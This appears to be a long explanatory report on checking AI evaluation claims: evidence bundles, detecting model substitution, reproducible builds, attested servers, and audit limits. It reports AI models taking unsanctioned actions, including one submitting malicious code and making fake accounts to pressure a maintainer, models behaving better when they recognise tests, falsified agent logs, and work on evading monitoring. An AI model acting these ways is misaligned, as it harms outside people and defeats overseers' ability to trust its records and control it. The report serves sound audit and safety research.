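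Test environments can also change unintentionally. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, fixes the version of its own code but downloads fonts from an online location whose contents can change, so an agent that reads the screen might see something slightly different in a later run. AI graders cause a similar problem if their verdicts aren't published. This is the case with MMMU, a test of questions about images, which uses another model to mark 53 open-ended questions.

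The cost of a full re-run varies widely, but the computing is cheap for a simple list of prompts. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds on one graphics chip, using a model with 8 billion parameters. At the price Schnabl and colleagues measured for a similar model on an ordinary graphics chip, the half a million tokens in the hospital's test would cost about 60 cents and take about 41 minutes, while the pharmacist's 33 hours of reading would cost far more.

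Evaluations of agents cost more to re-run. A full replay of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, requires about 15 gigabytes of files and the software environments to run them, on top of the cost of the model. The most expensive example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which could cost about $400,000 to repeat without free model access. For tests of this size, most buyers will have only the stored evidence to work with.

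### How often the evidence survives

In August 2026, Qin and Tong examined how often public evidence is good enough to reconstruct a past result. They used Inspect Evals, a community collection of tests for Inspect, the evaluation software developed by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. They worked from one fixed version of the collection, which contained 124 eligible evaluations. For each evaluation, they looked for the evidence behind a past claim, such as which of two models scored higher. They could analyse only 14 because the other 110 lacked something essential.

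For 103 of those 110, they recorded the first obstacle they met:

| First obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| They could not tie the source material or results to one exact version | 47 |
| Nobody had published the compared models' answers to the same tasks | 35 |
| The AI grader's verdicts, or the answers it graded, were missing | 9 |
| Other problems, such as no rule for missing results or no clear definition of what the score measured | 12 |

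The remaining seven came from a separate random sample of ten evaluations and mostly had similar gaps. In one, a cybersecurity test with 78 tasks, a run of Google's Gemini had stopped after 42. Counting the other 36 as failures would invent results, while leaving them out would score Gemini on fewer tasks than its rivals.

A test can be good even if its record is missing. Many of the 110 came with working code, so anyone could run them again today, but a new run would not show whether the old claim was right. The missing evidence would often take up little space. The images in MMIU, another test with questions about pictures, take up about 25 gigabytes, but comparing past scores requires only each model's multiple-choice answers and the matching question numbers.

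Qin and Tong warn that their census describes one collection at one moment and does not estimate how common the problem is across the field. They searched only the public material that each evaluation linked to, so some of the evidence may exist elsewhere. Comparing several models also takes more evidence than checking the hospital's single score. Still, an evidence bundle is designed to prevent the three most common obstacles. It is untested whether bundles would do so in practice, and Qin and Tong propose a trial in which evaluators register their claims and keep the required evidence from the start.

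### Same outcomes, different ranking

Complete evidence can still support more than one result. TheAgentCompany, which gives AI agents office tasks, was one of the 14 evaluations that Qin and Tong could analyse. They compared published results for two runs on the same 34 tasks, one with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and one with its Claude Sonnet 4. The Haiku run won by 36% to 22% when unfinished work earned partial credit, but the Sonnet run won by five tasks to four when only completed tasks counted. The test's documents describe both scoring rules, so someone re-checking the result could confirm either winner.

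Qin and Tong's main example is AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, so a lower score is better. They had already audited AgentDojo, so it is not among the 124. They took the recorded outcomes for three models and changed only the scoring rule.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, by the published rule | Attacks that succeeded, counting only runs in which the agent also completed the user's task |
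|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2% | 19.7% |

Claude ranks as the safest of the three under both rules, but Gemini and GPT-4o mini swap second and third place. The choice of rule therefore matters only to a buyer deciding between those two.

This example is weaker evidence than TheAgentCompany that accepted rules can disagree. Qin and Tong call both rules "documented readings", but in their appendix they list the second as their own proposal and class it as disputed. They leave that rule out of their main analysis, where the ranking of all three models stays the same. However, TheAgentCompany's result under the stricter rule depends on a single task.

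The hospital's refusal test could have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot refused 960 of the 1,000 prompts, failed to refuse 20 and timed out on the other 20. Leaving out the timeouts gives a refusal rate of 98%, and counting them as failures gives 96%. Both figures come from the same stored answers, so the hospital can't tell which one the auditor should have reported unless the auditor committed to a rule for timeouts before the test.

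## Is the tested model the one the buyer receives?

The hospital's 98% applies to one combination of model, hidden instructions, filters and serving software. The developer can change any of these after the audit without renaming the product.

| Change after the audit | Example | Would a hash of the model file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | The developer trains the chatbot further on customers' conversations | Yes |
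| Compression | The developer stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Yes |
| New hidden instructions | The developer tells the chatbot to be less cautious about medicines | No |
| New filter | The developer relaxes the program that blocks answers about drugs | No |
| Serving fault | A bug changes how the software picks each word | No |
| Substitution | The developer sends some requests to a cheaper model | Only if the hash comes from the file that is actually running |

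Some of these changes are innocent. Compression lets a model run on fewer chips and may do little harm, although the version that Schnabl and colleagues compressed to 4 bits lost 7.5 points on knowledge questions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company might also send requests to another model because the advertised one is busy. A bug can also make a model with the right weights give wrong answers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

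The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections to well-known models sold by three such resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. A failed identity test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and these results are little evidence about developers who sell their own models. But a hospital that buys its chatbot through a middleman has reason to check which model it receives.

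A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can check that it received the tested model by hashing the files and comparing the result with the hash in the audit report. This check doesn't work when the hospital reaches the model over the internet, because the developer can send the right hash while running a different model.

### Comparing samples of answers

The first checks for remote models compared their outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test. They counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers match less often across the two sources than within a single source, the models probably differ. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the checker can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often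 a gap as large appears.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial connections to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released, and each check cost less than a dollar.

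Cai and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could evade such tests by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, which makes the difference harder to detect. The company could also recognise well-known test prompts and answer those with the genuine model, so a hospital that re-ran the auditor's published prompts could get perfect results while its patients got another model. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the model its name helped little, because models can rarely report their own size or precision and a hidden instruction can make one model identify itself as another.

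Newer tests address some of these weaknesses. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. An honest company's settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas substituting another model for some requests adds a few odd ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a service with a fingerprint taken from a trusted connection to the same model, and estimates the share of requests sent to a different model. This method suits closed models such as Claude and GPT. The hospital's auditor could take such a fingerprint during the audit, using prompts it keeps secret, and give the fingerprint to buyers for later comparison.

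### Re-computing the answer with DiFR

DiFR (Divergence-From-Reference), published in November 2025, checks individual tokens instead of general resemblance. It normally relies on both sides knowing the seed. At each step the software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to the score the model gives each possible token, and picks the token with the highest total. The check works like this:

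1. The company and the checker agree on the model, its precision, the settings and the seed.
2. The company generates an answer in the ordinary way and hands over the text.
3. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole answer into its own copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position in a single pass, which is usually faster than writing the answer was.
4. The checker adds the same random numbers and sees which token it would have picked at each position.
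5. If the two picks match, the divergence is zero. If they don't, the divergence is the gap between the totals for the checker's token and the company's.
6. The checker averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the range it has measured on honest machines.

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.3 for "doctor", 5.2 for "pharmacist" and 2.3 for "friend", so it would pick "doctor". If the company's answer has "pharmacist", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "friend", the gap is 3.0, and a few gaps like that would point to a different model or different settings. When two machines run the same model with the same settings, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

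Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random batch of tokens from an altered model diverges more than a random batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For 4-bit compression of a model with 30 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.9993 with batches of 300 tokens, so the honest batch would diverge more in about seven of every 10,000 pairs.

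A second version, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to reach 0.9997. It compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer. The company shrinks them to a short fingerprint, using a random method both sides know, and sends it with the answer. The checker computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. A company that ran a compressed model would also have to run the full one to produce good fingerprints, which would cancel the saving. But a company could write any text and then compute valid fingerprints for it, so the fingerprints do not show that the model generated the text.

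An auditor who might accuse a company of cheating needs a test with very few false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only performance at false-alarm rates below 1%, the two figures fell to 0.977 and 0.985. Both rounded to 1 with slightly more evidence (1,000 tokens or four fingerprints). Smaller changes were harder to detect. It took several thousand tokens to reliably detect that only the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits. Even with 10,000 tokens, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

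DiFR requires the checker to have the model's weights, so it suits open models and developers checking their own servers. The hospital cannot use it on a closed chatbot. An auditor with a confidential copy of the weights could run the check for the hospital if the developer also disclosed the seeds and the hidden instructions. No seed is needed at temperature zero, but a dishonest company could serve the model correctly only at that setting.

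Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving a small Llama model, with the temperature set to zero. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format with an older hidden prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. DiFR thus detects a departure from the agreed set-up but does not show whether the answers got worse. That is still useful for an audit, because a different hidden prompt can change how often a chatbot refuses requests.

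### Checking a secret model while it serves customers

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe how an auditor can make a similar comparison without holding the weights. They reason that a company saves money only by cheating on many requests, so checking a few at random is enough. The developer first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. For each answer, its server saves the scores used to choose each token and sends the customer a hash of them.

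The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the hash. The developer must then run the committed model on the same sequence of tokens and prove how far its scores are from the saved ones. The auditor sees the distances but not the model. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, rounding in honest runs produced a large distance at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit version and 11% for a substitute model with 8 billion parameters.

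Guo and colleagues set the threshold to flag fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers, a rate they estimated by extrapolating from only thousands of answers. At that threshold, a single check caught 42% to 99% of substituted answers, depending on the models and questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions.

Repeated checks can catch cheating that a single check would probably miss. Suppose a company compresses the model for one request in ten, and each check of a compressed answer has a 1% chance of catching it. An auditor who makes 3,000 checks a day has a 95% chance of at least one hit that day. Guo and colleagues would allow up to three hits a day, to avoid punishing an honest company for bad luck. Under that rule, the auditor has about a 35% chance of rejecting the company on a given day, and about a 95% chance of rejecting it at least once in a week if the cheating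 continues.

Saving the scores slowed the servers by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but few requests would need one. The prototype ran the check in an enclave on an ordinary processor instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, so its results still depend on trusting the chip maker.

The method assumes that the company cheats on at least a tenth of all requests and cannot recognise the auditor. A developer that gave a cheaper model to just one small hospital would be cheating on far less than a tenth of requests, and an auditor sampling all its traffic would probably miss it. The hospital would need the right to demand proofs for its own requests. If the developer had replaced the model for all of those requests, five checks would have a 93% chance of exposing it, even at the lowest detection rate of 42% per check.

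### Rebuilding compressed model files

A hospital that runs an open model itself may not be running the weights the developer signed. The developer usually signs the full-precision weights, but many users download a compressed file made by somebody else. That maker's signature does not show that the file came from the developer's weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) apply the method of reproducible builds, repeating the compression on the original weights and comparing the files bit for bit.

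They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Under their rules, none included enough information for a stranger to repeat the compression. The original weights and other source data were available for up to 148 of the 198, but all 198 lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which GGUF has no field for.

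Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections by one publisher. The published information was enough for only one. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The first detail was whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which changes the rounding. The second was the precision used for each part of the model, because a model labelled "4-bit" can have many parts stored at other precisions. The eighth file came from older software whose output also depended on the type of processor.

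Compression software often uses statistics about which weights matter most, gathered by running the model on sample text. These statistics also have to be published as a file, because recomputing them from the same text can give slightly different numbers. When Liu and Tsai used recomputed statistics, 141 of the model's 335 parts changed. The rounding problem is easier to fix, since one compiler setting made the tested builds agree across two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

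Checking a random sample of the file would take less work, but Liu and Tsai prefer to rebuild all of it, because an attacker may need to change very little and a sample would probably miss a single altered block. Sampling also requires the checker to confirm that the original weights for each sampled block are genuine, and with an ordinary hash this means downloading the whole original model anyway.

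Tiny changes to a model can alter its answers. Liu and Tsai edited the numbers representing a single word in a compressed model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests did not detect the edits because each was small enough to pass for a harmless difference between builds. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

An exact rebuild cannot expose a fault in the original. Other researchers have made full-precision models that behave well until somebody compresses them. If a vendor compressed such a model without tampering, the file would match the rebuild exactly and still be dangerous, so the hospital's auditor should test the compressed file as well as its source.

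### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large AI service that lets outsiders check whether its servers run the software Apple has published. The service, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In a post dated June 2024, also titled *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to put a hash of all the code on these servers in a public transparency log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's hardware attestation against the log and refuses any server whose software is not listed. Apple also promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it.

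The phone makes this check automatically for every request. Secretly changing the software would cut the altered servers off from customers, and a logged change would leave a permanent record. By contrast, when Google first released its similar service, Private AI Compute, it relied on an external auditor to review the design and planned to add more independent verification later.

*OpenPcc* (2026) points out that Apple both runs the service and makes the chip that attests to its software. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that Apple lacks fully reproducible builds for the service, so researchers can inspect the published machine code but cannot fully confirm which source code produced it. Apple has partly addressed *OpenPcc*'s objection for newer servers. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Nvidia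 chips in Google's data centres. There, for components that could leak users' data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer.

None of this shows whether the model gives good answers. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) found Apple's controls over setting up the servers effective, but the accountants expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and the accuracy of the answers was outside their scope. A phone can confirm that it has reached the published software, but that software can still give a patient the wrong dose. A hospital chatbot built on this pattern would need a log that covered the weights, hidden instructions and filters as well as the program code. The auditor could then tie the 98% to one entry in the log, and the hospital could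 set its computers to block any other version.

### How long an audit result lasts

An audit report describes a system as it was during a past period. Ernst & Young's opinion covers the year to 30 April 2026, and the firm signed it eight weeks later. The firm warns that its conclusions may not hold if the system later changes or if needed changes are not made. A separate notice bars most outside readers from relying on the report.

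The date of a chatbot's audit matters less than whether the system has changed since. If it hasn't, the 98% remains a fair description of how it handles those prompts, though patients may start asking different questions. If the developer replaces the model the morning after the audit, the score is already out of date. The strictest rule is in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave design, where the server won't start unless the model's hash matches that of the audited model. Under that rule, even an improvement to the model requires a new audit.

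A more practical rule would base the new test on what changed. If the developer alters only a filter that screens finished answers, and the auditor kept the unfiltered answers, the auditor can run the new filter on those. New weights, stronger compression or new hidden instructions can affect any answer, so the auditor has to rerun every prompt.

The hospital's contract should require the developer to give notice of every change to the model, and the hospital can also test for unannounced changes. Gao and colleagues designed their test to compare a service's answers with its own earlier answers as well as with those of a trusted copy. In their experiments, the test detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training was on computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Detecting a change would not show whether the refusal rate had changed, but it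 would be a reason to repeat the audit.

A month in which the comparison finds no difference is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues caution that a service that passes once may behave differently later, so the hospital would have to keep repeating the comparison at unpredictable times, with prompts the developer has not seen.

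## What a successful replay does not certify

Suppose the hospital downloads the evidence bundle, confirms every hash and signature, and re-scores the answers. It counts 980 refusals out of 1,000, exactly as the auditor reported. Before it can conclude that the chatbot will refuse its own patients' dangerous requests, four things have to be true:

1. The record is intact, meaning that nobody has changed the files since the auditor hashed them.
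2. The score follows from the record, so the published scoring rule gives 98% when applied to the stored answers.
3. The test measures the property, so a chatbot that refuses these prompts is one that refuses dangerous medical requests.
4. The property holds in use, with the hospital's patients and in the months after the test.

Replay supports only the first two, and the second only if the auditor committed to a scoring rule in advance, because the same AgentDojo results ranked two models in opposite orders under different scoring rules.

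As a rough calculation, suppose the hospital is 95% sure of the record and the score, 80% sure that the test measures the right thing and 80% sure that the result will carry over to its patients. It can then be about 61% sure of the conclusion, and a perfect replay raises that to 64%. If the hospital distrusted the auditor and was only 60% sure of the score, replay would raise its confidence from 38% to 64%. Replay therefore helps most when the buyer doubts the auditor's figures, but even then the test's validity limits what the buyer can conclude.

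A buyer can also replay a system's logs exactly and still misunderstand how it behaves. *Auditability Is Not One Property* describes eight small agents trained separately on the same task. Their logs replayed exactly, and the rules that summarised their logged behaviour overlapped substantially. But in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance.

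### Records that were false from the start

Hashes and signatures protect a record only after someone adds them, so they cannot show that it was true or complete at that point. *Hearsay*, from September 2026, studies this problem in AI agents. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log, which is often all an auditor has afterwards. *Hearsay* examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements, and a model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16. The human reviewers checked other findings but not this one.

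The researchers then added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness falsify its own log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. It rejected messages for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Those logs contained no false entries, but they gave no sign that anything was missing.

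Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered logs. Three language models and a panel of people read logs from five harnesses working on 14 programming tasks. The models correctly named the fault an agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. The researchers then removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 logs. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. The people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Another model noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42%.

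The researchers got much better results by adding a separate program, outside the harness's control, that recorded every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. A script compared this record with the harness's log. Events missing from the log had been omitted, while entries that appeared only in the log had been invented or changed.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs with a third company's model. The script found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs. In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it would also have flagged 37 of 115 clean logs.

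A model that knew the rules then tried to get fabrications past the script. It failed whenever it wrote new text, but succeeded all 35 times it reused a real sentence from the same log. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. These are good results for a simple method, although no task lasted more than seven minutes and one operator ran everything.

The hospital's auditor could likewise send its prompts through a third-party logging service. If the auditor invented ten good answers, re-scoring would not detect them, but they would have no match in the service's log. A model provider's records can also serve as a check. In *Hearsay*, the provider's own copies of 708 calls all matched the ledger. But the hospital's provider is the developer, which wants a high score at least as much as the auditor does. The logging service would also miss any trial runs the auditor did elsewhere.

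An AI agent under test may be able to tamper with the evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, but recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the software that records its actions as carefully as any other security system.

### Records that leave something out

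An accurate record can be incomplete because nobody noticed a gap. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling files for METR, and those files contained a fourth incident.

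Repeating the first search on the same files, however carefully, could not have revealed the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider exposed a gap before the outsider had read any of it.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, present a procedure for checking claims about AI research agents. Their software reproduces each pass or fail from stored records, but they marked every pass as lacking a formal certificate because they had collected the records themselves. A certificate would require an independent authority to approve the question, hold the hidden test and register the records before the runs began.

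### How much a test covers

Coverage is the share of relevant behaviours, conditions and records that a check examined. Even a perfect score on an honest test leaves room for rare failures. If a system fails none of n independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result is

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. Suppose the chatbot had refused all 1,000 prompts. With α at 5%, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%. A hospital whose patients sent 10,000 such requests a year might then see 30 dangerous answers. Re-scoring the file a hundred times doesn't help, because n is still 1,000.

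Ning and colleagues use this formula to test whether fresh agents could match a research result without seeing the original agent's experiments. For each of two results, none of 96 attempts succeeded, so the success rate was below 4.7% at α = 1%. But if the true rate were 1%, 96 attempts would have only a 62% chance of producing at least one success.

Rare behaviour matters more when a system can act. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In ten of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted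 malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

If Mythos 5 misbehaved at the same rate in every batch, one re-run would have a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong. A buyer would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any unsanctioned action, and 128 runs for the same chance of seeing an event as rare as the most severe case, which occurred in one run in 43.

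Auditors can respond by testing more conditions, such as other languages and repeated requests. But 1,000 prompts spread evenly over ten conditions leave 100 for each, and a model that passes all 100 could still have a failure rate of 3%. The auditor should also state what it left out, such as conversations in Spanish or longer than one message, although an auditor the developer pays may prefer a short list. Stating the exclusions does not improve the test, but it lets a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients see that the 98% does not cover them. Anyone with the prompts can also look for exclusions the auditor failed to mention.

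### AISI's replayed scenario

AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked the software maintainer. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack.

During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary of its work. The researchers recreated the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

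With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. Fewer models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

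This is a failure of construct validity. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a question-and-answer test, and anyone could have reproduced that score, but its answers did not predict what it would do when given a task to finish. The hospital should be equally careful if its chatbot can order repeat prescriptions as well as answer questions, because a list of single prompts doesn't show how the chatbot will act halfway through a long job.

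### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back in other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
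| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because an attack looked too difficult. It might score lower where attacking is easier.

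The scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct. The Claude models released after it attacked far less, but they mentioned this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much safer the newer models have become and how much better they have become at recognising a test.

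Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be harmed, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

Repeating a test that a model recognises repeats the error. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as a test, a its failure rate on those, and b its failure rate on prompts it takes to be genuine. The test then measures

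r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose the hospital's chatbot recognises 80% of the auditor's prompts as a test and refuses all of them, but fails on 10% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, which gives the reported refusal rate of 98%. Patients' prompts don't look like a test, so the refusal rate for them is 90%. More re-runs would only bring the measured average closer to 98%. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the chatbot gave those answers. An enclave would hide the prompts from the developer, but the chatbot would still have to process them and could still recognise them.

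Fresh, hidden prompts stop a developer from training on the test, but a model may recognise a new test from its style. More realistic prompts should help. The auditor could adapt them from real patients' messages, with names removed, and send them among ordinary traffic.

Where the developer allows access to the model's reasoning, the auditor can also store it in the bundle and report how often it mentions a test. Other people could then recount those mentions, but the count may well understate how often the model suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named a test of its conduct 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true figure could lie anywhere in between.

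Watching the chatbot in use avoids much of this problem. A pharmacist could read a random sample of real conversations in which patients made dangerous requests. If she found no failure in 300, the hospital could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1% for its own patients and copy of the chatbot. But patients are exposed to the failures before anyone finds them.

Some behaviour may appear only once a model is in use. The essay *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting staff use an earlier Mythos model more widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks on a network were hard to test in a short time.

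### Facts that nobody can re-run

Buyers cannot re-run a test to check claims about a company's staff decisions, its security or its use of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains many such claims. It argues that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Part of the argument concerns how Anthropic monitors its models inside the company.

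Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could therefore have checked every figure in the public version and still formed too favourable a view.

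This is the strongest recent case for auditors with private access, but the review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal account, so they could correct the public picture only as far as Anthropic was candid with them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The examples remain secret, so everyone else has to trust METR about what they show.

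METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on non-public information.

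The public and private versions of the same section also left different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

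Inspecting a company's systems can reveal more than reading its reports. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They read the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff to find out what fraction of the agents' work was monitored and whether an agent could in principle switch the monitoring off. They found several new weaknesses and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

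Safeguards can also lapse. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers. A test can show how well a classifier works while it is running, but not when it ran or for which customers.

If access is private, the public must trust the judgement of whoever has it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and companies find it harder to hire friendly ones. She also thinks most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so she wants evaluators to investigate open questions instead of only checking what companies assert. She concedes that full openness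 is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code used in its analysis.

AISI and Anthropic found a partial solution for the July transcripts. A few researchers from each organisation read the originals, and a larger group read redacted copies. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. This amounts to a private replay, in which organisations with different interests examine the same evidence. It suits material too sensitive to publish.

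The table applies these limits to claims a developer might make to the hospital. "Proof" covers both zero-knowledge proofs and tests run in an enclave.

| Claim | Replay | Proof | Auditor's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refused 980 of these 1,000 prompts | Confirms the count from the stored answers; a re-run can expose many invented ones | Shows that a committed model gave the answers and that the rule yields 980 | Needed only where the definition of a refusal is unclear |
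| The record includes every run | Exposes gaps against a plan published beforehand | Covers only the runs that someone submitted | Can compare the record with server logs, invoices and contracts |
| The prompts are a fair test of medical safety | Lets others read the prompts and dispute the choice | Cannot establish this | Can defend the choice with reasons and state the exclusions |
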